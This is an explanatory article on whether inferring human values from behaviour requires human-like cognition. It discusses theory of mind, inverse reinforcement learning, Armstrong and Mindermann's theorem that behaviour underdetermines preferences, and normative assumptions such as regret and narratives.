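# Arguments that learning human values requires human-like cognition

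## What learning someone's values involves

People constantly judge what others want from what they say and do. Suppose a man tells his colleagues that he wants to quit smoking, and a week later one of them sees him lighting a cigarette outside the building. He may want to quit and have lapsed, or he may want to smoke after all. Most onlookers would decide which almost immediately.

Engineers in artificial intelligence (AI) aim to build systems that act on what people want, so they ask whether anything other than a human being could reliably judge what someone values. Philosophers and psychologists have asked how people make these judgments, and some of their answers suggest that doing so requires a human-like mind. "Learning human values" and "human-like cognition" can each mean several things, so evaluating that claim requires specifying what both phrases mean.

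The smoker's values are what he wants or cares about, including what he would endorse if he thought it over. His colleague can observe only his behaviour, which so far consists of one announcement and one cigarette. This behaviour fits a lapse, but it also fits a change of mind, an announcement made only to please his wife, and a belief that one a day does not count. The evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well, which is called underdetermination. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) discuss a stranger who walks up to someone in a restaurant and starts speaking a foreign language. He may have a question and think the other person speaks only that language, or he may hope to impress or to get a laugh. Background knowledge rules out some of these explanations (for example, a dour man is not trying to get a laugh), but often several remain. According to *Occam's razor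 is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), preferring the simplest explanation does not remove the problem. People still reach verdicts, using their ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others, which is called theory of mind.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed volunteers a harmless case similar to the smoker's. On a small street map, a figure sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop near the end and goes in there instead. Thirty-one people who knew nothing else about him wrote down explanations. They tended to suppose that he did not know of a closer branch of the same shop, or that he liked this branch better, and less often that he had given in to temptation. In a separate experiment, volunteers had already seen evidence that he preferred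 the café, and knew that he knew the area. With this background, they rated temptation highest as an explanation for the same walk. Fifty more people saw three outings, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, and 54 percent of them judged that he preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is indistinguishable from an even split, but simply counting visits would have favored the doughnut shop.

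Hyperbolic discounting is a well-known formal model of this sort of temptation. In this model, the pull of a reward drops steeply at first as the delay grows, then levels off. A simple version divides the reward by one plus the delay in days. A hundred dollars now then beats 110 dollars tomorrow, by 100 to 55. Thirty days earlier, the 110 dollars is ahead, by about 3.44 (110 divided by 32) to 3.23 (100 divided by 31). So a person can sincerely plan to wait for the 110 dollars and then take the hundred when the day comes, even though he likes money as much as he did a month before. Similarly, a smoker can want on Sunday evening to quit and then light up at eleven on Monday, without any change in his values.

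### Predicting, stating and caring

Sometimes "learning human values" means only predicting choices. Evans and colleagues argue that a model can predict well and still miss what someone values. Their example is a person who smokes daily, regrets it and wishes to quit. A program with this smoker's purchase records might predict the day of the next purchase but contain nothing about the wish to quit.

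Stating correctly what a person wants is different from predicting what he will do, and it is harder to check. A colleague who predicts when a smoker will have his next cigarette can wait and see. No single event can settle whether the smoker wants to quit, so the colleague can only collect more evidence from what he does and says, such as whether he has asked a doctor about nicotine patches or how he talks about smoking when there are no cigarettes nearby. Researchers face the same difficulty. Evans and colleagues compared their program's conclusions with volunteers' judgements, and they name finding another standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

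Someone can also know another person's values and be indifferent to them. A marketing manager at a tobacco company might know which customers want to quit and still send them discount vouchers. Caring about what a smoker wants means being ready to act for its sake, so his wish to quit would be a reason to stop offering him cigarettes. But caring does not guarantee knowledge. An aunt who wants the smoker to have whatever he wants might buy him cigarettes because she believes smoking is his one pleasure and doesn't know he wants to quit.

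Psychologists draw a related distinction between cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. *Growing decision-making* says that infants catch other people's emotions automatically, and that deliberate efforts to understand those emotions come later, during childhood. The marketing manager has cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. Someone can also have affective empathy without caring about the other person, since a colleague who catches the smoker's craving may just light a cigarette herself. The terms themselves are not settled. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled a panel of specialists, and 85 percent of those who answered favoured replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", a general word for attributing mental states. For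 "empathy" alone, 82.5 percent accepted a definition close to affective empathy: experiencing what others feel while keeping it distinct from one's own feelings.

### What "human-like cognition" can mean

A mind can resemble a human mind by sharing its assumptions about people. The colleague assumes that what a man says calmly over lunch counts for more than what he does during a craving, that regret afterwards suggests a lapse, and that hardly anyone wants lung disease. She could not have learned these assumptions from his behaviour, because she needs them to interpret it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* uses the term "normative assumptions" for such beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct.

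A mind might instead share human concepts, such as craving, quitting and lapsing, which sort the man's conduct into the categories he would use himself. It might share human reasoning processes, the steps that lead from beliefs and wants to a decision, including flawed ones like the discounting that makes Monday's cigarette seem so important. Or it might share motivational machinery, the mechanisms that make things matter to an agent, which in humans are innate drives, emotions and the brain's reward signals.

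A real or imagined mind can have one of these without the rest. A rat dependent on nicotine shares much of the smoker's motivational machinery but has no concept of quitting. An economist may assume, as a matter of method, that people want whatever they choose. Because he starts from that assumption instead of the usual one, he concludes that the smoker wants to smoke, even though he knows what others mean by a lapse and gives in to cravings himself. The doughnut eater on the street map is, in the software of Evans and colleagues, a short program that assigns numbers to restaurants and discounts the distant ones. Another version predicts its own weakness and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Both reproduce a piece of human reasoning without feeling hunger. A programmer could also write a system with the fixed rule that calm statements outweigh acts done under craving. That system would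 classify the smoker's lapse as most people do, without having any cravings itself.

We can test a claim that learning values requires "human-like cognition" only if we know how the learner must resemble humans and whether it must predict a person's values, state them correctly or care about them.

### Simulation and theory-theory

The term "theory of mind" refers to an ability and, despite the word "theory", implies no particular account of how that ability works. *Vicarious representation* notes that the term in this sense covers both of the main accounts that philosophers and psychologists have given. Quesque and colleagues would prefer to keep the term for one of those accounts, but 66 percent of their panel used it as a synonym for mentalizing.

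On the simulation account, the colleague reads the smoker by running her own mental processes on his situation. She imagines having his beliefs and wants, makes a decision from them without acting on it, and uses that decision to predict his. Morton, in *Folk Psychology*, gives the example of a driver who sees a deer run into the road in front of the car ahead. She expects that car to brake and swerve because she would do so herself, and she starts braking before its brake lights come on. To explain a past act, a simulator tries out pretend beliefs and wants until some combination yields the act. Usually many combinations do, so the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, who developed the account, say she starts from her own beliefs and wants. In Goldman's version, she assumes, until she learns otherwise, that other people share her basic likings for such things as food, love and warmth.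 In Gordon's, she follows a "principle of least pretending" and departs from her own view of the world only where the other person's behaviour forces her to. Morton sees a real advantage in starting from oneself. Someone who wants a small coffee, and has coins for a machine that sells only large ones, could buy a cup and drink half, buy it and sell half, or wait and buy half of somebody else's. A theory of motivation permits all of these, and people narrow the list by expecting others to reason in the way that comes naturally to themselves.

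Theory-theory is the view that people read minds by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. One principle might be that a person who wants something, and believes a certain action will get it, will decide on that action, other things being equal. Another might be that people giving up a habit tend to slip when tired. Most of this knowledge is tacit, and Goldman has objected that nobody can write the principles down with any precision. Stich and Nichols, who defend theory-theory, reply that nobody has written down the complete grammar of a language either, yet speakers plainly know grammar. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes versions in which it is largely inborn, in which children inherit it through their culture as they do reading, and in which each child builds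 it by testing hypotheses.

Only simulation suggests that the reader must resemble the person she reads. Stich and Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how a new aeroplane will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can test a model in a wind tunnel. Only the second method needs something that resembles the plane in the respects that matter. In simulation the reader's own mind is the model, so her result will tend to be right only if her decision-making works much as the other person's does and her pretend beliefs and wants are close to his. Theory-theory requires knowledge rather than resemblance, and a mind that lacked this knowledge could in principle acquire it without becoming more like a human being.

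The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) reconstructs an exchange that brought out the need for resemblance between minds. Daniel Dennett argued that simulation is really a use of theory. A person who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can only draw on what she knows of physics, and imagining another person's beliefs should be no different. Goldman and the philosopher Jane Heal answered that other human beings, unlike a bridge, are relevantly similar to her, so she can let her own mind run without a theory of how it works. Frank Jackson replied that she must then at least assume the similarity, which would itself be a piece of theory. The rejoinder is that the similarity only has to exist, just as salt's molecular structure makes it dissolve in water whether or not anyone knows chemistry. If the rejoinder is right, simulation depends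 on how the two minds are built, and a simulator who was built differently could not make up for it just by assuming that she was similar.

How similar the reader must be to the other person depends on what she is trying to read. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* likens theory-theory to "cold", unemotional thinking and simulation to a "hotter" process that relies on the reader's own motivations as well as her reasoning. Heal defines simulation more narrowly. She thinks people can simulate rational steps from one thought to another, such as the step from wanting sushi and knowing a restaurant's number to calling it, but need information to work out how a drug affects someone's mind. Since nicotine is a drug, on her view a colleague who has never smoked could simulate the man's reasons for quitting but would have to learn about his craving some other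 way. Many researchers now think that people combine the two methods. Morton suggests, in what he calls a speculation, that people have a small core theory of what minds contain, a capacity to simulate, and a loose collection of tips about when simulating works and for whom.

There are two arguments that an AI would need to resemble humans in some way to learn their values. The first, the argument from shared assumptions, is that people can tell what others want because human minds interpret behaviour using the same built-in assumptions, which a differently built mind would lack. The second, the argument from motivation, is that inferring what people want requires motivational machinery like that of the human brain.

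## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what someone wants

The argument from shared assumptions rests on a mathematical result from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The result is that however long an observer watches someone, she cannot work out what he wants unless she already assumes something about how he turns wants into actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and a program searches for a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead receives records of someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it.

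Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review connecting the field with economics, they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to build machines that behave well in a particular domain. They pointed out that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. For example, "Get to the airport without hitting anything" is shorter than a list of every turn of the wheel, and it still applies when a road is closed.

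To infer rewards from actions, a program needs a behavioural model, which is a rule that connects the two. The simplest is optimality, where the person always does what is best for him. Another common choice is Boltzmann rationality, where he is more likely to pick better options but doesn't always pick the best one. The probability that he picks an option is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the option's value and β sets how consistent he is. If one of two options is worth one unit more than the other, he picks it about 73 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 95 percent when β is 3.

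Researchers already knew that a person's behaviour can fit several different sets of rewards, even when the observer has the right model of how the person chooses. Doubling every reward does not change which actions are best, but this is harmless because the person's preferences stay the same. A commuter who always takes one road may like it or may have no alternative, and an observer can find out by watching him in other towns. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann add, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that the observer also does not know how rational the person is, and that more watching does not remove this difficulty.

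### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function represents what he wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all his good sense, biases and blind spots. A planner and reward function are compatible with his policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, so she can already predict what he would do in any situation.

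The smoker from the earlier example faces three situations, each with two options. On Sunday evening he throws his cigarettes away. On Monday at eleven a colleague offers him one and he smokes it. On Tuesday he passes a pharmacy and buys nicotine patches. Most people would say that he wants to quit and gave in to a craving. The table compares this interpretation with three others, listing the score for the option he chose, followed by the score for the alternative.

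| Situation | What he does | Alternative | Wants to quit | Zero reward | Reward for each chosen action | Its negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | throws the pack away | keeps it | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Monday | smokes | refuses | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Tuesday | buys patches | walks past | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |

On the usual reading, the planner picks the higher-scoring option except during a craving, when it picks the lower-scoring one. This matches the observed behaviour on all three days.

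The zero reward goes with an "indifferent" planner, which outputs this same policy whatever the reward function is. On this reading, the man wants nothing. The reward of 1 for each chosen action goes with a "greedy" planner, which takes whichever action scores highest at that moment. It throws the pack away, smokes and buys patches because each of those scores 1 and the alternative scores 0. On this reading, he wanted exactly what he did, including Monday's cigarette. The negative version goes with an "anti-greedy" planner, which takes the action with the lowest score. It chooses the same three actions because −1 is lower than 0, and on this reading the man failed to get what he wanted each time. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate.

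Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the indifferent planner always does this. Suppose that a reward function records only which option is better in each situation. There are then eight possible reward functions and eight possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 8⁸ (16,777,216) planners. For each reward function, 8⁷ (2,097,152) of them produce the man's policy. Because this number is the same for all eight reward functions, an observer who thinks every planner equally likely learns nothing from the man's policy about what he wants.

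The next result concerns regret, the gap between the best score an assistant could have earned for someone and the score she earned. Suppose she makes all three choices for the man, who wants either to quit every time or to smoke every time. She loses a point for each choice against his wishes, so the worst possible regret is three. If she throws the pack away, buys the patches and lets him smoke on Monday, her regret is one if he wants to quit and two if he wants to smoke. Whatever she does, the two figures add up to three, so at least one of them is one and a half or more.

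*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves the general version, for machines whose reward signal may be false. The proof takes the environment with the widest gap between the best and worst achievable totals and pairs it with a copy in which every reward has the opposite sign. A policy's regret is how far its total falls short of the best achievable one. Its regrets in the two environments add up to the gap, so in at least one of them its regret is at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to an assistant with complete information about a person's behaviour but none about the person's planner.

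### Why simple explanations do not help

Results of this kind usually no longer hold once the observer prefers simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. One might hope that "he wants to quit but gives in to cravings" would have a shorter program than the degenerate pairs.

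No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code. The degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, because a programmer who has the policy can build each of them with a few more lines. In one of them, the reward function gives a score of 1 to whatever the policy does, and the planner picks the action with the highest score.

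Choosing the simplest reading of someone's behaviour also cannot separate a reading from its opposite. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs before it plans, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. In the smoker's case, the reversed reading is that he wants to go on smoking, does the opposite of what he wants on Sunday and Tuesday, and acts on what he wants only during a craving.

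These proofs depend on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same task in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the usual reading of the smoker and every other pair takes a million characters. Simplicity would then favour the usual reading, but only because the designer gave it the shortest program.

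Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages. They list the operations that build the degenerate pairs, such as attaching a zero reward, taking the highest-scoring action and reversing both signs. A language is reasonable if these operations add no more than a small constant to the length of a program. They leave the size of the constant to intuition, and there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language. The listed operations are basic, and in most languages taking the highest-scoring action is a short loop, which helps answer the possible objection that they chose the definition to suit the theorem.

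Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent planner with zero reward is still about as simple as the policy by this measure. The other two degenerate pairs also stay simple, provided that the planner can read the reward function's source code. Considering only the reward function's simplicity favours the zero reward, and considering only the planner's favours the greedy and anti-greedy planners.

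Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the usual reading is more complex than the degenerate pairs. A proof would need a formal definition of a reasonable reading, and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They instead argue qualitatively that a full account of someone's biases must include the size of each one, and that these sizes vary in ways that are hard to predict. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine.

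That shows that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information, but the policy might contain all of it too. So they also argue that choosing a reading requires decisions that cannot be derived from the policy. For example, people disagree about which answer to a well-known gambling puzzle is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one, which they treat as an indication, not a proof.

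Armstrong later argued more briefly, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so behaviour alone cannot reveal them. One reader doubted this, since human behaviour contains a great deal of information, much of it unrelated to what anyone wants. Another answered that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all behaviour and is simpler than any account that includes biases. The conjecture remains open, but even if it were false, the usual reading of the smoker would be only as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own opposite, so a preference for simplicity would still not select it.

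### One call at poker

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a case in which both readings are ordinary, so the result does not depend on absurd planners, such as a person who reliably does the reverse of what he wants. Alice is playing poker with Bob, who has been betting very confidently. The cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and she holds two more kings. That gives her a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. She could fold, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

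If Alice wants money and goes by the odds, she expects to win, so she calls. But she might instead be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. If she also takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, she expects to lose, so she calls. Calling is rational in both cases. Her call does rule out some combinations of desire and belief, since she would fold if she wanted money and believed Bob had the tens, but it doesn't reveal what she wants or what she believes.

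In practice, an observer could watch Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, or could ask her, although people have reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. More evidence helps only if the competing interpretations predict different evidence. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for two possible worlds that generate identical records but call for different actions. Any method of choosing an action has the same records to work from in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one, and in at least one world it is wrong half the time or more. Reliable statements of preference, experiments or a justified restriction on the possibilities can distinguish the two worlds, but treating Alice's statements as reliable requires an assumption about her.

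An observer might also look at how Alice makes her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants money, as long as the variable labelled "cards" really represents the cards. If Alice were human, the observer would have to know what her brain activity represents.

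### Values and files

Some readers object that the proof misunderstands what values are. They compare values to the files on a computer's disk, since both are useful for describing systems too complicated to follow in detail. Someone who could simulate every transistor in the computer or every particle in the smoker would not need to mention files or wants. These readers argue that the same proof, with "files" in place of "values", would seem to show that computers have no files. A related objection is that physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, even though stranger divisions would fit just as well, and nobody concludes from this that physics is hopeless.

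The comparison shows that values can be real even if nobody can derive them from behaviour. But people identify files by a rule, such as that files are whatever appears in the file viewer. The matching rule for values would be that people's actions serve their values better than most other actions would. This rule excludes the anti-greedy planner, and it is an assumption about how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that an observer has to add an assumption of this kind. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, because people do judge what others want.

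Usefulness in prediction cannot settle which account of someone's wants is correct. Suppose one account says a smoker wants to quit but gives in to cravings, and another says he wants to smoke. Both predict exactly the same cigarettes, but an assistant should hide the pack if the first is true and hand it over if the second is. Physicists don't have this problem when they separate laws from starting conditions, because nobody has to act on the laws alone.

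### What observers can learn when they know the planner

The theorem applies to an observer who knows nothing about the planner. She can learn much more if she knows something about it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider a person who really is Boltzmann-rational. If the observer knows how his environment works and how steeply he discounts the future, with enough data she will find a reward function that ranks every policy in the same order as his own.

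Choices can reveal what someone wants even when that person plans badly, provided the observer knows how they plan. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes an example with two rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer cannot tell from her path which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals his preference to anyone who knows that he is an optimist. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) deals with people for whom attention takes effort and who use it sensibly. It derives inequalities that their choices must satisfy, which give a range of possible wants and levels of effort rather than a single answer.

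How much the observer can learn depends on how much she assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, she can do well at identifying his best option by guessing that it is whatever he chose last. But she cannot learn how much he likes the other options, because any method of estimating this would fail for some viewer who fits the assumption. If she assumes instead that his choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern, she can estimate the relative value of every option from how often he picks it.

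Small errors in the assumptions can also be harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, or who chooses more randomly than the observer assumes. If a reward function close to the true one explains his behaviour, what the observer learns carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour does. The proof doesn't cover people who never choose at random, because the observer uses the randomness to judge how much better one option is than another.

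A model of how someone chooses can fit their behaviour well and still be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a maximum entropy model, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality. This model can explain any policy that takes every available action at least occasionally. A program that uses it will therefore produce a reward function even for people who do not choose in the way it describes, and that function may not match what they want.

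### Wrong models of human error

Suppose the smoker accepts a cigarette on eight Mondays out of ten. A Boltzmann model with β set to 1 fits this by assigning smoking about 1.4 units more value than refusing. The model allows for random slips, but it counts a mistake he makes most of the time as something he wants. Rohin Shah, who has worked on this problem, said in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan that for the model to explain a systematic mistake without counting it as a preference, the person's mental coin would have to come up tails every time.

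Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. The optimality model tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best policies for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of his mistakes, but the smoker doesn't meet that condition on Mondays. None of the standard models is guaranteed to identify the best policies if the observer is wrong about how the person discounts the future or how his environment works. At the time, Skalse and Abate expected an observer who was nearly right about these things to get a nearly right answer.

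Two years later they proved that no such guarantee exists. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated.

Suppose an observer thinks a man values tomorrow at 95 percent of today. She could add to her account of what he wants a reward of 950 points for entering a certain street and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it, which everyone who enters must do the next day. Her predictions would not change, because at that rate the visit is worth 950 minus 950, or nothing. But if he really values tomorrow at 90 percent of today, the visit is worth 950 minus 900, a gain of 50 points, which could outweigh everything he actually cares about. With larger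 rewards and penalties, a much smaller error in the discount rate would have the same effect.

These worst cases show that an observer could go badly wrong, but not how often she would. Skalse and Abate note that she might avoid some of these cases by ruling out strange reward functions in advance, although she would have to be sure that she had not ruled out the true one. They also leave open whether the result on discount rates extends to hyperbolic discounting, the pattern in the example of Monday's cigarette.

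People can also look irrational because the observer has misjudged what they noticed or knew. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a driving task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Its baseline is a conventional method that assumes unlimited attention. This method is given the true rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and can add a bonus for driving over ice. It can therefore mistake a driver who failed to notice the ice for one who wanted to cross it.

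*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers medical records that leave out something the doctor saw. A sound decision then looks poor, and a standard program learns misleading rewards from it. The paper's method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. This relies on the doctor's actions being nearly right, so the method would treat a real mistake as a sign of missing information.

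An obvious response is to let a program learn how people go wrong, which Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that assumes she overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

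In their experiment, twelve simulated agents moved around small grid maps in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or too confident or too cautious about risk. Half of them also made random errors. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and inferred the rewards from the agents' behaviour. They then measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

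Assuming that the agents were optimal earned 67.0 percent on average, and assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 79.7 percent. A network that first learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards earned 89.5 percent. A network with no known rewards earned 86.4 percent when it started out planning almost optimally and then adjusted to the data. Without that starting point, it had to learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch, and it earned 2.6 percent. A random reward function would earn roughly the same, as the theorem would lead one to expect. Both successful versions also assumed that each agent planned in the same way on every map.

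The network planned imperfectly, which lowered its results. For an optimal agent, an exact planning program reached 98.1 percent, while the network that had learned from known rewards reached 86.9. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support that conclusion for agents that made no random errors. Over all twelve agents, however, the exact program averaged only 71.9 percent, and for two of the error-prone agents it reached less than 9 percent. The researchers could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones because all the agents were simulated, but with real people they would have had no true reward function to check against.

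## The argument that people share built-in assumptions about each other

The theorems of Armstrong and Mindermann apply to human observers as much as to machines, which is why the two infer that people share normative assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* adds that people did not learn these assumptions from observation, and in later essays Armstrong drew a consequence for other kinds of mind. The whole argument has four steps:

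1. Someone's behaviour, however completely an observer knows it, fits many incompatible accounts of what he wants, and preferring the simplest account does not pick out the right one.
2. People nevertheless judge what others want. Their judgements largely agree, and help them predict what others will do.
3. People must therefore share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they did not learn from observation.
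4. A mind without those assumptions would misread people, however intelligent it was and however much it observed.

The first step is the mathematical result, and the second relies mostly on everyday experience. For example, Armstrong says that people usually agree on whether someone is angry and, in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* (2018), that most people think drinking alcohol makes a person less rational. Another example is anchoring, the tendency to pay a price close to a number one has just heard. Nearly everyone calls this a bias because hardly anyone believes that people value paying such a price.

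These are easy cases, and people agree less about harder ones. Armstrong and Mindermann list disagreements between cultures and between individuals, and note that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values. The third step can establish shared assumptions only to the extent that people agree, so these disagreements limit it.

### Armstrong's empathy and prediction modules

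Armstrong's version of the argument answers what he considers a strong objection to the claim that nobody can infer wants from behaviour. The objection is that people do this every day. Their friends often confirm their guesses, and the guesses help them predict what their friends will do next. Armstrong explains this by saying that people have an empathy module E, which estimates what others want, and a prediction module P, which uses those estimates to predict others' behaviour. He expects the modules to vary little from person to person, because evolution tends not to redesign what already works.

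Let K be the smoker, and let h_K be the record of his behaviour in ordinary circumstances. H and J are two of his colleagues. The smoker also knows his own deliberations, and ȟ_K stands for this internal history. Armstrong's claim is that

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

The first half means that the two colleagues reach similar answers when they use their own modules on the same record, for example that the smoker wants to quit and lapsed on Monday. The second half means that the smoker reaches a similar answer when he uses his module on himself. Armstrong concludes that the woman is right and the theorem is also correct. She can work out what her friends want, but only because E already contains the assumptions that the theorem requires.

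He adds that E and P evolved together, so P should be expected to predict well. Their shared evolution also makes successful prediction weaker evidence that E is accurate. A shopkeeper whose scale reads ten grams heavy can still charge the right prices if she used the same scale to work out her price list.

Armstrong accepts that the modules work well only in typical situations. They would start to fail on people who had altered their own minds, on AIs, and on combinations of the two. He considers the characters in *Star Trek* more typical than people in seventh-century China, because most of the characters are modern humans with a few traits exaggerated. The modules also differ somewhat between cultures. He cites the psychologist Joan Miller, who found in 1984 that Americans tended to explain an action by the person's character, while Indians gave more weight to the circumstances.

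In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* (2020), Armstrong notes that people also attribute motives to things that have none, such as the wind, the stars and the stock market. He takes this as a sign that E is a product of human evolution and does not follow from logic alone. He thinks that if humans met aliens, each side would probably misjudge the other's motives, however much information it had. Mistakes about the wind are easier to correct than mistakes about people. A sailor who attributes motives to the wind will forecast worse than one who reads a barometer, but two opposite accounts of the smoker can predict exactly the same behaviour.

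### Regret and narratives as normative assumptions

An observer can include a normative assumption in her starting probabilities or apply it as an adjustment whenever she observes something, with the same result. Observation cannot confirm the assumption, so Armstrong, in *Normative assumptions: regret*, treats it as part of the definition of what someone wants, rather than as a way to discover something already settled.

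One candidate for a shared assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Armstrong tests it with the example of a man who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability. The man says he is happy with his gift if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. His remarks could reflect a preference for the sword, but speaking is also an action, so they could instead reflect preferences about what he says. Let α be how much more he values having the sword than having the phone. Let β be how much he likes saying "happy" whatever he received, γ how much more he likes saying it after getting the sword, and δ how much more he likes saying it after getting the phone. If he is fully rational, his remarks show that β + γ is at least zero and that β + δ is at most zero. They show nothing about α, because he may simply enjoy praising swords and complaining about phones.

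If the observer assumes that he means what he says, she can conclude that he values the sword at least as much as the phone. It is still possible, though odd, that he wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails to. But if he repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says that he wanted it, the simplest explanation is that he acts and speaks rationally. A preference for simplicity was no use by itself, but it helps once the observer has made a normative assumption.

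The assumption about regret has exceptions. A man who unwraps a present from a beloved but formal relative may not say what he thinks of it. A reader of the essay pointed out that someone who regretted every choice would reveal nothing by regretting one of them. Armstrong suggests asking people when regret is genuine, but the observer would then have to assume their answers are right.

In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong looks for the assumptions behind the word "bias". In the usual anchoring experiment, volunteers sit in a calm university room, and a number that means nothing to them changes the price they offer. Armstrong imagines a second version in which the seller instead compliments some volunteers and insults others, and those who receive compliments offer more. In a third version, the volunteers also know that the exchange will be broadcast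 to the world. Armstrong would call the first change in price a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between, even though the change could be the same size in all three. The difference is that people care about insults and their reputations, but not about random numbers.

He attributes this to narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. People use them to explain behaviour by a few broad emotions, such as shame or joy, and to treat a small, isolated preference as a quirk. Narratives also determine which circumstances can reasonably affect a choice. For example, nobody thinks a man irrational for preferring cereal to curry at breakfast and the reverse at lunch.

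Even a standard demonstration of irrationality relies on judgements of this kind. A money pump is a series of trades that someone accepts one by one, ending up with less money and nothing in return. One of Armstrong's readers objected that a person who enjoyed making the trades would just be paying for entertainment. To call that person irrational, an observer has to assume that people don't enjoy such trades.

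Armstrong considers dealing with people who lie about what they want by training a program on a database of statements labelled as lies or partial truths, and points out that the labels would be human opinions too. An observer who questions people must also decide what to ask. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so choosing among them requires a theory of what values are. For example, an interviewer might ask a woman whether she keeps promises under pressure to find out whether she values integrity, but he would need to understand integrity to know that the question was useful.

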